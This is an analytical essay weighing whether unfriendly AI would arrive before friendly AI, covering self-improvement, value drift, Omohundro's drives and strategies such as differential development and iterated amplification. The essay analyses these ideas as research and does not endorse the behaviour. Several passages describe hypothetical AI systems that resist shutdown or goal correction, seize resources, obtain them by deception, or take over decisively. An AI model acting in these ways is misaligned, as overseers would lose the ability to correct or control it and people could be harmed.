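# Would unfriendly AI almost inevitably arrive before friendly AI because of a computational advantage?

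## Friendly AI, self-improvement and what it means to arrive first

Friendly AI is hypothetical AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it becomes more capable. Unfriendly AI is powerful AI whose goals conflict with human values, whether from hostility or mere indifference. Researchers who expect machines to overtake people have disagreed since the early 2000s about which kind will come first. One camp holds that unfriendly AI will almost inevitably come first, because a builder who skips the theory and checking needed to make AI friendly has less to do, and because cheap computing power helps that builder more than a careful one. This claim rests on a few older ideas about machines that improve themselves.

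### Friendly and unfriendly

The word "friendly" in this sense comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applies it to AI systems that are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and that benefit people and do not harm them. The definition covers what a system does without specifying how it works inside, and it does not require a copy of the human instinct for friendship. The system must also remain friendly after it becomes far cleverer than its makers, so Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that works only because the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs. He summarised good conduct in one line as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and added that the line would make sense to his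 fellow humans but not to an infant AI.

Nine years later Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defined friendly AI more compactly as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". Under this definition, an AI's goals must be good and must stay that way as it improves itself. Much of the dispute about whether friendly or unfriendly AI would arrive first is about how much extra work that stability requires. They also explain that humans need energy and materials to survive, so a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task) could end human life without malice if it had another use for all the available energy.

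People now mostly write "aligned" and "misaligned" where Yudkowsky wrote "Friendly" and "unFriendly". Alignment Forum's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on a website for safety researchers, dates the switch to "AI alignment" to around 2015. The terms are not exact equivalents. Developers call a present-day chatbot aligned when it does roughly what they intended, whereas friendliness was always a standard for much stronger systems. An AI could also be perfectly aligned with one person or group whose aims are bad for everybody else, which would make it aligned but unfriendly. Evidence about the alignment of current models is therefore relevant to friendly AI, but applying it requires some extrapolation.

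### Self-improvement, goal stability and value drift

The idea of runaway improvement in machines goes back to I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

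Suppose engineers need two years to build an AI slightly better than they are at building AIs. If that AI needs one year to build its successor, the successor needs six months, and the time keeps halving, the infinite series of generations fits inside four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). In practice, a physical limit would interrupt the series if nothing else did. The halving is also an assumption. If the easy improvements come first and every generation therefore takes as long as the one before, progress is steady and there is no explosion. Yudkowsky and colleagues recognize both that better AIs could speed up improvement and that running out of easy improvements could slow it down. They admit that the rate is hard to estimate but still expect it to be high. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell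 them how to keep it under control.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) explain in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that the process is recursive because the AI improves the intelligence that does the improving. A partial version already exists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that as of May 2026 Claude generated more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebases. People still had to do part of the work, and the company described the time its staff spend reviewing machine-written code as a new bottleneck. In a closed loop, where AI did all the work, progress would not have to wait for people.

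Muehlhauser and Bostrom add a second accelerant, computing overhang. If the software for general intelligence proves very hard to find while hardware keeps getting cheaper, there will be a great deal of idle computing power to run the software once somebody finds it. Human-level AIs could then soon outnumber people, and each might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. Computing power can thus matter to the order of arrival by shortening the time available to correct a mistake after the first success.

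An AI that repeatedly improves itself may or may not keep the goals it started with. Goal stability means that an AI's goals remain the same through its self-modifications or across its successors. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate it with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. He would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill, because the result would be terrible by his present wishes. For the same reason, an AI that judges each proposed rewrite of itself by its present goals should reject a rewrite that changes those goals.

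The paper states that the example holds only if the AI can correctly predict how a change will affect it. That would be hard for an early and rather clumsy system. The paper describes a million successive code changes, all of which must avoid catastrophic effects. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would survive the whole sequence only about 37% of the time.

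Value drift, the failure of goal stability, is an unintended change in an AI's goals during training, modification or replacement by a successor. In a 2008 lecture, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro described an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). It then works against its former goals as competently as it once pursued them. A project can in principle reach superintelligence without anyone, including the AI, making sure that the AI's goals survive each improvement. This is the unstable-goal path, and people who expect unfriendly AI to arrive first usually have something like it in mind as the faster route.

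A friendly AI also has to stay open to legitimate correction while protecting its goals against accidental change, which is harder than doing either alone. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, gives the example of an AI in a car factory with the absolute goal of painting cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists a change of goal because it predicts that it would then paint fewer cars green. It would also resist any attempt to make its goals more open to correction. The article's remedy is to build the AI from the start to treat its goals as probable, correctable guesses about what people want. According to the article, this would take little effort compared with building the goal system at all, but it would not happen by itself.

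### Why clever machines need not have good goals

Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is right and do it, because intelligence, in the relevant sense, is skill at finding plans that achieve an end, and that skill can serve any end. They call intelligence and motivation "logically orthogonal axes", meaning that a designer could in principle give a machine of any intelligence almost any goal. They point out that even among people, some are brilliant and immoral while others are dim and thoroughly decent. The argument seems sound as a claim about what is possible, but it does not establish how likely an unfriendly AI is. The Alignment Forum entry infers from it, together with the drives described below, that the vast majority of possible superintelligences would be unfriendly. But engineers do not pick a mind at random from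 the set of possible minds; they train and select systems, and discard those they dislike. How far that shifts the odds depends partly on whether human values are complex, in the sense that they have many independent parts and do not compress into a short rule.

The other half of the worry is that very different goals lead to similar and dangerous behavior. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) defined "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He called a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and the drives follow from that definition plus some obvious facts about the world. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire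 more computing hardware and energy, which would improve its play, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owned them before. It has similar reasons to copy itself, so that more chess gets played, and to improve its own algorithms. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the example to goal stability: if a programmer tried to add checkers to the robot's goals, the robot would resist because playing checkers would take time away from chess.

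Omohundro allowed for exceptions, which he regarded as odd cases. A system might gain from changing its goals if the goals refer to their own stored copy, if storing them takes up scarce memory, or if visibly committing to retaliate would deter an enemy.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) raises the broader objection that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its programmers defined, which consists of legal positions and moves. With a thousand times the computing power, the program would look further ahead on the board, but it would never consider guarding its power cable, because the cable is not in that space. This is plainly correct about ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro's choice of example invites the objection. But his premise was a system that models the wider world and picks actions in it, and a program that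 writes and runs code on a networked computer already has other machines within its search space. The objection therefore shows that the drives apply to fewer systems, but it does not exclude the most capable ones. Omohundro himself did not treat the drives as a proof of doom. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that he had seen no evidence that creating goals aligned with human values is extremely hard, though he warned that simple proposals tend to reproduce the same behavior in a more complicated form.

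### What "first" means

In this dispute, arriving first means being the first AI able to decide the outcome for everyone, including whether any later AI gets built, not just being the first clever program. Yudkowsky reached this point by imagining the alternative, in which each new AI that surpasses human ability sets up its own domain and leaves the others alone. Most of these AIs are good, but sooner or later one is an aggressor. Everyone not protected by an existing superintelligence falls to it, and the sequence ends. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. He therefore thought it likely that a friendly AI, if it came first, would become a kind of operating system for the whole solar system and would prevent such an aggressor from doing harm.

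On this view, a friendly AI would be useless if it arrived second. Yudkowsky and colleagues compare the first superintelligence to the first molecule able to copy itself, which was neither sophisticated nor robust but shaped all later life because it was first. The comparison is suggestive but weaker than it looks, because the first replicator had no competitors, whereas the first superintelligence would appear in a world with governments, armies and perhaps several other AIs only months behind it. People disagree about whether it would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world and stop all rivals.

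### The question

This sense of "first" raises two questions. How probable is it that the first system able to decide the outcome for everyone will be unfriendly? And is computing power the reason, or would haste, competition or a lack of theory make unfriendly AI arrive first anyway? Unfriendly AI could be very likely to arrive first even if computing power has little to do with it.

In 2001, Yudkowsky argued that the intelligence required to create AI falls slowly as computing power grows, and that somebody builds AI once it falls to the level of the best AI project. He thought the intelligence required to work out a theory of friendliness does not fall in the same way, because that problem is one of understanding and design. More computing power therefore makes AI easier relative to friendly AI, and waiting makes matters worse.

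Yet he expected differences in funding or talent to far outweigh the time saved by leaving friendliness out, because even a project that made an all-out effort at it would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. His exception was "supersaturated" computing power, such as a single machine with a thousand times the power of a human brain. A project with such a machine could breed an AI by directed evolution (mass variation and selection of programs) instead of designing one. Friendliness would then become the main demand on the programmers' time, and a project that skipped it would finish ahead of the others. He guessed that humanity might survive with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. These predictions came from an untested theory, at a time when a single chip managed about a billion operations per second, but the structure of the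 argument has lasted: the size of the advantage depends on how much computing power there is and on what people can do with it.

A fair reading of "almost inevitably" is a probability of about 95% or more that unfriendly AI would arrive first, even with capable people trying to prevent it. The Singularity Institute took the risk seriously but declined to go that far in 2010, remarking that there would be no point in trying to intervene if the outcome were predetermined.

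Writers fall roughly into three camps. Some hold that unfriendly AI will almost inevitably arrive first, because building an AI with friendly goals always takes longer than building one without regard to its goals. Others think this order is likely but avoidable, given enough early safety research and enough restraint among the leading developers. A third group denies that there is a race, either because making an AI capable and making it friendly are largely the same work or because no single system will ever be able to decide the outcome for everyone.

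## The case that unfriendly AI comes first

People who expect unfriendly AI first usually begin by describing how an AI project would go if nobody took special care. Yudkowsky (2008) gave such a description in *What I Think, If Not Why*, during a long public disagreement with the economist Robin Hanson. He listed his positions there without defending them.

### The default case and the desired case

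Yudkowsky expected an AI to reach a point where it could make strong improvements to itself and keep doing so. Its abilities would then rise to near the limit of its existing hardware, a jump he called "FOOM". In his default case, the researchers who set this off have only shallow insight into what they have built, and their AI improves itself haphazardly. Each change makes it more capable on balance, but some changes may also shift its goals. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes won't alter its goals, and it keeps whatever goals it has at that point.

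An AI can protect its goals only once it is intelligent enough, and the changes that make it intelligent put those goals at risk. By the time it can protect them, they may no longer be the goals its makers wrote, and it would have just as much reason to protect the new ones. This can happen even if nobody wants a bad outcome. Yudkowsky thought good intentions were common and easy to have, and that careful researchers were the ones who could tell a strong assurance from a weak one.

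In his desired case, the makers have deep insight, and the AI never makes a change that could alter its values. This must hold through a billion self-modifications in sequence. If each change carried a small independent risk of corrupting the goals, a 95% chance of surviving all billion would require a risk per change of about one in twenty billion. No practical amount of testing could establish a figure that low, which is why people who take this case seriously talk about mathematical proof. The proof would cover the rule by which the AI searches for actions, but not the effects of those actions in the world, which nobody could prove.

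The friendly project also has to find the right goals to protect. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what the whole human species would want after full reflection, rather than follow a list of things the programmers happen to like, and then to replace its own code with whatever had the most coherent support. The careless project doesn't have to do either task.

Yudkowsky did not think the argument needed a jump lasting only days, and he regarded two years as fast enough. A processor core running at two billion cycles per second performs about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential operations in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. That seems right about secrecy, but it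 makes the outcome depend on whether a local project stays hidden or protected, which depends on institutions as much as on computers.

A commenter on the list raised a more basic doubt. A program that learns to optimize one kind of loop can improve its entire code that way and then have nothing left to improve. Ordinary programming tools have done this for decades without any explosion. An explosion depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. In other writing from the same period, Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which depended on how many new fissions each fission caused. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement produces about 1,700 in total before the chain dies out. If it leads to 1.0006 more, the chain can continue indefinitely. The comparison explains how a slow approach could end in a sudden jump, but nobody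 knows the corresponding number for AI, or whether it would stay above one as the easy improvements ran out.

### The argument in six premises

Put together at its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Somebody will build an AI that improves itself far beyond human ability, and the first such AI will decide the outcome for everyone.
2. That AI will be friendly only if its makers give it suitable goals and those goals survive every improvement. Luck will not be enough.
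3. A project can build a self-improving AI without understanding it well enough to meet those conditions.
4. The understanding that such a project lacks takes a long time to acquire, and extra researchers and computers speed up that work less than they speed up the rest.
5. Once it is running, an AI that does not check its goals improves itself faster than one that does.
6. At least one project able to take this shortcut will take it, and nobody will overtake or stop it.

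Therefore unfriendly AI will come first.

Of the six premises, 4 and 5 are separate reasons why the shortcut is faster, and either could be enough. The other four must all be true. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time. For the conclusion to reach 95%, each of the four would need a probability of nearly 99%, even if the shortcut were certain to be faster.

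### Four meanings of "computational advantage"

Computing power matters to this argument in several ways that writers often fail to distinguish. The argument doesn't require an unfriendly AI to run better than a friendly one on the same machine. The two could have identical abilities and differ only in their goals. The four claims below are about how people build an AI, how it improves itself and how much computing power it has to devote to its goals.

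| Advantage | How it would work | Where it enters the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware replaces understanding | Large-scale search finds a design that works before anyone can explain it | Premise 3 |
| Capability research divides better | More people and machines speed up capability work more than friendliness work | Premise 4 |
| The AI skips goal checks | It accepts useful changes without first making sure that its goals survive them | Premise 5 |
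| Simple goals cost less | The AI spends less on working out what it wants and accepts fewer limits on how to get it | A contest between AIs that already exist |

### Hardware in place of understanding

Premise 3 draws on Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that more computing power lowers the intelligence needed to create AI, so anyone who succeeds while computers are still barely adequate must be exceptionally able. He remarked that anyone who could build an AI on a Pentium III, a home-computer chip of the time, would be vastly smarter than he was and, he hoped, would also know far more about friendliness.

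As computers improve, that reassurance disappears. With enough computing power, any good programmer might be able to create an AI, and with far more, somebody might create one by accident. Yudkowsky therefore thought it best to create friendly AI soon after computers first made AI feasible.

He also expected that an AI with plentiful hardware might be less intelligent when its rapid self-improvement began. A less intelligent AI is worse at judging what each change will do to it, so its goals have more opportunity to drift.

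Brute force also makes directed evolution a practical way to build an AI. Yudkowsky thought this method made friendliness harder, though "not too much harder". This is surprisingly mild wording for a claim that later readers have relied on heavily. If evolved or trained systems are only a little harder to make friendly, a careful, well-funded project could still catch up.

This argument is in tension with what the same people said about intelligence. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes intelligence as mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture as mostly a matter of deep insights. Two years later, Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem requiring new insight, and that faster chips alone would not solve it. If that were true, researchers with shallow insight should fail to build a self-improving AI at all, and the default case would not happen.

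One way out is that the insights needed to make a machine intelligent may differ from those needed to keep its goals stable, so a team could have many of the first kind and very few of the second. The other is that a team finds a good architecture by trial and error and never fully understands it. Modern language models fit the second description fairly well. Developers choose a general design and a training method, then let an automatic process adjust billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. On this point, the default case has held up better than the theory of intelligence that accompanied it.

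That supports premise 3 but does not settle it. Developers can build chatbots they do not fully understand, but the premise is about an AI that improves itself far beyond human ability. The final stage of that improvement may still require the kind of understanding that would also make friendliness easier to achieve.

### Work that does not divide

In June 2013, while asking whether faster economic growth was good for humanity's chances, Yudkowsky argued that unfriendly AI research would divide better among many workers than friendly AI research. He expected friendly AI research to be more mathematical and to depend more on insight, whereas the builders of an unfriendly AI could more easily cobble together lots of pieces. He added separately that unfriendly AI research would probably gain more from brute-force computing power.

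Suppose that making an AI capable takes 1,000 researcher-years of work that people can divide freely, while making it friendly takes fifteen one-year steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. With 100 people on each job, the capability work takes ten years and the friendliness work takes fifteen. Doubling the number of people on both cuts the capability work to five years but leaves the friendliness work at fifteen, so the gap grows from five years to ten. Real research is much less tidy, but Yudkowsky had this mechanism in mind when he wrote that he would prefer a world with a deadline in 2055 to one with a deadline in 2035.

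He considered the length of this chain of research the most likely reason humanity would fail to get friendly AI. His main worry was the theory of stable self-improvement, and a possible second was transferring the right goals into the machine.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, broke the argument about growth into separate claims and said he could not see how anyone could defend giving any of them a probability above one half. He put the probability that all of them were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied with odds of 5:1 or 10:1 that the long-term future depends on the goals of a self-improving agent. He gave odds of 2:1 to 4:1 on the key hypothesis about parallel work, that friendly AI involves insight-heavy problems which are harder to divide than work on the many cobbled-together designs that might produce an unfriendly AI. He called this hypothesis the main weak point of the argument,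 though he thought the opposite claim, that friendly AI research divides better, was weaker still.

Odds of 2:1 to 4:1 correspond to probabilities of about 67% to 80%. If they are treated as independent of his odds on the self-improving agent, the probability that both claims are true is about 56% to 73%. None of these figures is his probability that unfriendly AI comes first, because it could come first for other reasons even if friendliness research divided well, and could fail to come first even if that research divided badly. But the 2:1 to 4:1 odds are what a leading holder of the view gave for the computing part of it, and they are far below "almost inevitably".

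Yudkowsky objected that anyone can use this kind of multiplication to make an event look impossible, by splitting the route to it into many steps, leaving out alternative routes and giving each step a low probability. A moon landing would look hopeless by that method. He is right that each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and that some steps on such lists prove unnecessary. Christiano answered that this argument did describe one specific causal path, while it could be wrong in many different ways. Both points seem fair. They suggest treating the product as a rough check rather than an estimate, but they don't make the weakest step more likely.

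Christiano also disputed the claim's assumptions about research. He thought it would be ridiculous to argue that, because a safe dam requires good theory before construction begins, having more people work on dams would make them less safe by leading someone to stumble on an ad hoc way to build one. The comparison shows that a field that needs theory does not automatically suffer from growth. It is weaker for AI if a badly understood system can still work, because an engineer with no theory of dams will mostly build dams that fail, while a developer with no theory of goals may still build a capable machine. Experiments and research records are needed to determine how far computing and extra researchers favor capability work in practice.

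### One attempt and no rehearsal

Another reason for the lag is that people cannot safely practice building friendly AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) concluded that it is unlikely anyone could build a friendly AI before a general AI, meaning one that can move between domains as people do. They argued that friendly AI is more complex and cannot be tested incrementally.

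Programmers normally make software reliable by releasing it to a few users and fixing the problems they report. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that this would be a bad idea with a superintelligence, because one failure could be catastrophic and there might be only one test run. A team that cares only about capability can safely try again if its program turns out not to be very intelligent. Trial and error therefore works for capability until the team succeeds, but the most important test of friendliness comes after that point. This supports premise 4 without relying on the claim that mathematics is hard to divide.

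But the paper itself allows for some testing in advance. While AI is around human level, a person can play the AI in a test of the safety mechanisms. Developers can also study weaker AI systems for signs of goals that go wrong. So it is too strong to say that incremental testing is impossible. The main difficulty is that good behavior in a weaker system may not predict good behavior in a much stronger one.

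The point about complexity also needs correcting, because a friendly AI of the relevant kind is itself a general AI and so cannot arrive before general AI. At best, the first general AI will be a friendly one. Building a machine that is both capable and safe is, by definition, at least as hard as building one that is merely capable, but predicting which will come first requires knowing how much harder it is and how effort is divided. The paper reports that in 2016 about 10,000 scientists around the world were working on AI, and only about 100 people were fully engaged in safety. These figures are a rough guide to how effort was divided at the time, which reflected the priorities of the people involved and which funders can change. They are little evidence of how difficult the problem is.

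Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think every step toward friendly AI is impossible, which is a stronger claim than that unfriendly AI would come first. In their view, nobody can program human values into a machine because those values are inconsistent and keep changing. Even with a fixed set of values, limits on verification would prevent anyone from proving that a self-improving AI smarter than people would keep to them. The best available result would be a system that is probably safe.

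If Yampolskiy and Spellchecker are right, unfriendly AI comes first because friendly AI never comes at all, regardless of computing power. But a system with a 99.9% chance of remaining friendly would fail their standard, and most people asking which kind of AI will come first would count that system as friendly, or at least be very happy to have it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also don't consider disaster certain. They allow that general AI might prove impossible to build, that an AI might happen to be neutral toward people, and that growing awareness of the danger might reduce efforts to build general AI.

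### Harmful goals are easy to write

One argument for Premise 2 is that there are many more ways to give an AI a bad goal than a good one. Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, argued that harmful systems only seem harder to design than safe ones. He claimed that most simple utility functions, rules that assign a number to every outcome for the AI to maximize, would cause harmful behavior.

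He sorted harmful systems into seven categories. The mildest are "sloppy" systems, which designers meant to be safe but got wrong, and "simplistic" ones, which have unintended harmful side effects. The next three have the goals of controlling as much matter and energy as possible, using energy up, and destroying other systems. The worst two aim to frustrate the goals of other systems, or to create many new systems in order to frustrate theirs.

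Only the mildest categories are very relevant to a race between honest projects. They describe mistakes, which the default case depends on. The more severe categories mostly require someone to choose a terrible goal on purpose. Omohundro explains that once designs for powerful autonomous systems are widely available, a person could make one harmful with a simple change to its utility function.

Omohundro's argument raises a serious worry about misuse, but it assumes that a powerful AI already exists for a vandal to edit. If that original AI was friendly and able to decide the outcome for everyone, it would already be in a position to stop the edited copy. The argument is therefore better support for giving friendly systems policing powers than for the claim that unfriendly AI would arrive first.

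His claim about design also concerns only a small part of the machine. Two AIs with different utility functions may need the same methods for learning, planning and modeling the world, and those methods probably account for most of the design work. The developers of today's large models also don't write out a utility function. They shape behavior through training, so we can infer little about how easily a system will acquire a goal from how short that goal is on paper. Depending on what training favors, a system could easily acquire a simple harmful goal by accident, or be quite unlikely to. Whether human values are too fragile to survive such accidents is a separate question.

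### Skipping the checks

Premise 5 compares two AIs that are already improving themselves. In the default case, the AI accepts a change if it looks like a net improvement. In the desired case, it accepts a change only if it can also guarantee that its goals will survive. The second AI is at a disadvantage because it spends time and computing on each guarantee and has to give up useful changes that it cannot prove safe. If it finds 100 improvements and can guarantee only 60, it goes without the other 40 until it finds a way to verify them, even if the proofs take no time or computing.

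How large this loss would be depends on what an AI can prove about its successors. But the advantage may not last long, even in Yudkowsky's story. His unfriendly AI eventually becomes clever enough to do guaranteed self-improvement, and then its values stop changing. From that point it performs the same kind of checks as the friendly AI, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse the pill.

The advantage is therefore greatest in the early period, when the AI is capable enough to modify itself but too naive, or too poorly understood, to protect its goals. Skipping the checks could decide which kind of AI comes first if most of the growth in ability happens then, but if most of it happens later, both kinds spend nearly the same amount of computation on checks. *What I Think, If Not Why* does not say how long the early, haphazard period would last.

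### Are simple goals cheaper to pursue?

The remaining advantage concerns the resources an AI can devote to its goals while it competes. Omohundro argued that harmful systems can be more aggressive and use their resources more efficiently because the limits that guarantee safety do not constrain them. Safe systems would then need more resources to match harmful systems' ability to compute and act.

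The claim involves two separate computational demands, and the first is working out what the AI's goal recommends. Scoring a plan is very easy for an AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It is much harder if the goal is to do whatever humanity would want after full reflection, and that calculation may be too large ever to finish exactly. An AI that had to repeat it before every decision would lose to almost any competitor.

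Omohundro (2013) returned to the basic drives in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*. These drives make simple goals dangerous, but they also make complex goals easier to pursue. Whatever its final goal, an AI can first work on getting energy, computers and security, and leave the difficult questions about value until later. A friendly AI does not need a complete theory of human welfare to see that people should stay alive and keep their options open in the meantime.

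A friendly AI could limit how far it falls behind an unfriendly one by postponing the moral calculation that would slow its growth most. Suppose an unfriendly AI doubles its resources 20 times, which multiplies them by about a million. If a friendly AI starts at the same moment with the same resources, and devoting some of them to its goals slows its growth by 5%, it doubles them only 19 times in that period and ends up with half as much. If its goals slow its growth by 50%, it doubles them only 10 times and ends up with about a thousandth as much. Over a race of this length, a friendly AI could therefore tolerate a small continuing slowdown but not a large one.

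The second disadvantage, which is harder to avoid, is that a friendly AI has to restrict how it gets resources as well as what it does with them. It cannot take the electricity that keeps hospitals running, or carry out an experiment that might poison a city, even if doing so would help it grow. It also has to protect people while it competes, and an unfriendly rival can exploit that. These restrictions remain even if both AIs want resources. However, people might willingly give a friendly AI computers, money and legal protection that its rival would have to steal or obtain by deception. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much of the world's useful machinery people still control.

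An unfriendly AI's computational advantage over a friendly one matters only once both exist and neither has won. It cannot help a careless project finish sooner. At most, it helps an unfriendly AI overtake a friendly one that arrived at about the same time or slightly earlier. A head start could easily matter more. Omohundro compared a harmful system to a forest fire, which people can put out fairly easily when it is small but may be unable to contain once it has grown.

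He also thought that an attacker would need a certain multiple of a defender's resources to overcome it, and that a weaker defender might survive for a long time against an attacker with less. Nobody knew what the multiple was, and he considered it important to find out. If it is large, a friendly AI could hold out against a somewhat more efficient rival, but it could also fail to remove an unfriendly AI that was already established.

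## The rival views: avoidable, or not a race at all

Most of the premises behind the inevitability argument are about technology and research, but the last is about people: at least one project will take the shortcut, and nobody will overtake or stop it. Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano take the danger seriously but think people can change that. Ben Goertzel, Holden Karnofsky and Eric Drexler object to an earlier assumption, that friendly and unfriendly AI are two separate products racing each other.

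### Changing the order on purpose

Bostrom, a philosopher, proposed a strategy he calls differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. *Differential technological development*, an introduction compiled from existing writings, quotes his 2019 wording, which gives priority to slowing down technologies that raise existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) and speeding up those that lower it.

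Bostrom argues that people can affect how fast a technology develops, and perhaps which of two technologies comes first, even if they can't prevent a feasible technology forever. He therefore rejects the objection that such efforts are futile because somebody will eventually develop any feasible technology. Influencing the order would be enough here, since the dispute is about whether friendly or unfriendly AI arrives first.

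In the earlier example, capability work takes ten years and friendliness work takes fifteen. If the friendliness work starts six years before the capability work, it finishes a year ahead, even though nobody has found a way to divide it. Slowing both equally would not help, because at half speed they take twenty and thirty years, and unfriendly AI still comes first.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied this reasoning to computing. He thought faster progress in hardware was probably undesirable, because it would leave less time to learn how to control a superintelligence and would make it easier to build one by brute force. He was more hopeful about making people smarter. This would speed up research on both capability and control, but he expected it to help control more, because control depends more on foresight, while capability research can rely on trial and error. Bostrom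 therefore accepted much of the claim that computing power favors the careless, and treated it as a reason to care about how fast computers improve.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) extends the strategy beyond machines to ideas and institutions. It recommends easing the AI arms race so that developers take fewer risks and have more time to plan. Besides technical safety research, it suggests promoting philosophical sophistication, a cosmopolitan outlook and institutions that help people cooperate.

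Defenders of the inevitability argument can answer that a slowdown requires nearly everyone to cooperate, while a single project can take the shortcut. This problem is serious if hundreds of groups can afford to build the most capable systems, and much less serious if only a handful can. But Yudkowsky himself preferred a later deadline, which makes more sense if delay can change the result. If the order were already fixed, delay would offer more years of life but no better chance of friendly AI.

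### Making the safe version cheap

Christiano's programme requires less restraint. He wants a way to build aligned AI that is competitive, meaning nearly as capable and cheap as the best unaligned AI anyone could build with the same technology. The remaining difference is called the alignment tax. A company might accept a 1% tax out of ordinary caution. But if an aligned system needs ten times as much computing, even well-meaning developers will be tempted to skip alignment, and any agreement between them will need strict policing.

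The methods also have to keep working as AI improves. A technique that requires few extra resources for today's systems but fails on stronger ones would only postpone the problem.

Christiano's best-known proposal is iterated amplification. A person facing a hard question splits it into easier ones, has copies of the current AI answer those, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new AI to produce the combined answer directly. With copies of the new AI to help, the person can handle still harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano hopes each AI will learn from an overseer somewhat more capable than itself, because the overseer has several copies of the previous AI as assistants.

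The proposal uses the same kind of machine learning as an unaligned project would, so more computing power should help both, not only the unaligned one. The proposal still needs extra computation, because producing each training answer takes many runs of the existing AI. Some questions also may not split into easier parts. Yudkowsky has doubted that a system assembled from many well-behaved parts would itself behave well, or that training could copy the parts' good behavior closely enough. If he is right, small errors in one round will carry over into the next, and the proposal will have its own form of value drift.

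Christiano's approach could fail for technical reasons even if every developer wanted to use it, whereas Bostrom's could fail because somebody refuses to slow down. Progress on one makes the other easier, since an efficient alignment method requires little restraint from developers, and a pause gives researchers time to improve an inefficient one. On both views, the order of arrival depends on what people fund, discover and agree to, so neither man needs to claim that friendly AI is currently ahead.

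### Learning safety by building

Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, which the Singularity Institute had helped fund in 2008. Two years later, readers influenced by the institute commented on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, because its success would kill everybody. He replied in October with *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published.

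Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that progress toward advanced general AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for it, so he assembled one from what its supporters had told him. According to this argument, a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly, human values are fragile as well as complex, and a hard takeoff, the rapid jump that Yudkowsky called "FOOM", is fairly likely. The argument also holds that a hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will probably produce an AI with no respect for people's right to exist.

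He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but had more trouble with the others. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely until some AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected AI to approach that level gradually. He had no strong view about what would happen if a takeoff began from an AI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so.

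Goertzel proposed learning how to make AI safe by building early general AIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study these systems' ethics and intelligence together and develop a theory of both. People could then decide, with much better information, whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity and keep dangerous technologies in check. On this view, a careless project would gain little by skipping the safety work, because much of that work consists of the same experiments that make the AI capable.

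Goertzel warned that some "nasty people" might take the early systems and rush to create a superhuman AI that then did harm of its own accord. This scenario is close to the last premise of the inevitability argument. He considered it a real risk, similar to the risks of other advanced technologies, but did not expect it to result from his own work.

Goertzel had also sketched a design called GOLEM, which might keep its original goals while modifying itself, but he conceded that it was far too inefficient to run. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. These concessions help the other side, because if friendliness requires proof, and proof requires more computing power than anyone has, unfriendly AI will come first for a computational reason. Goertzel avoids that conclusion because he doesn't think friendliness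 requires proof.

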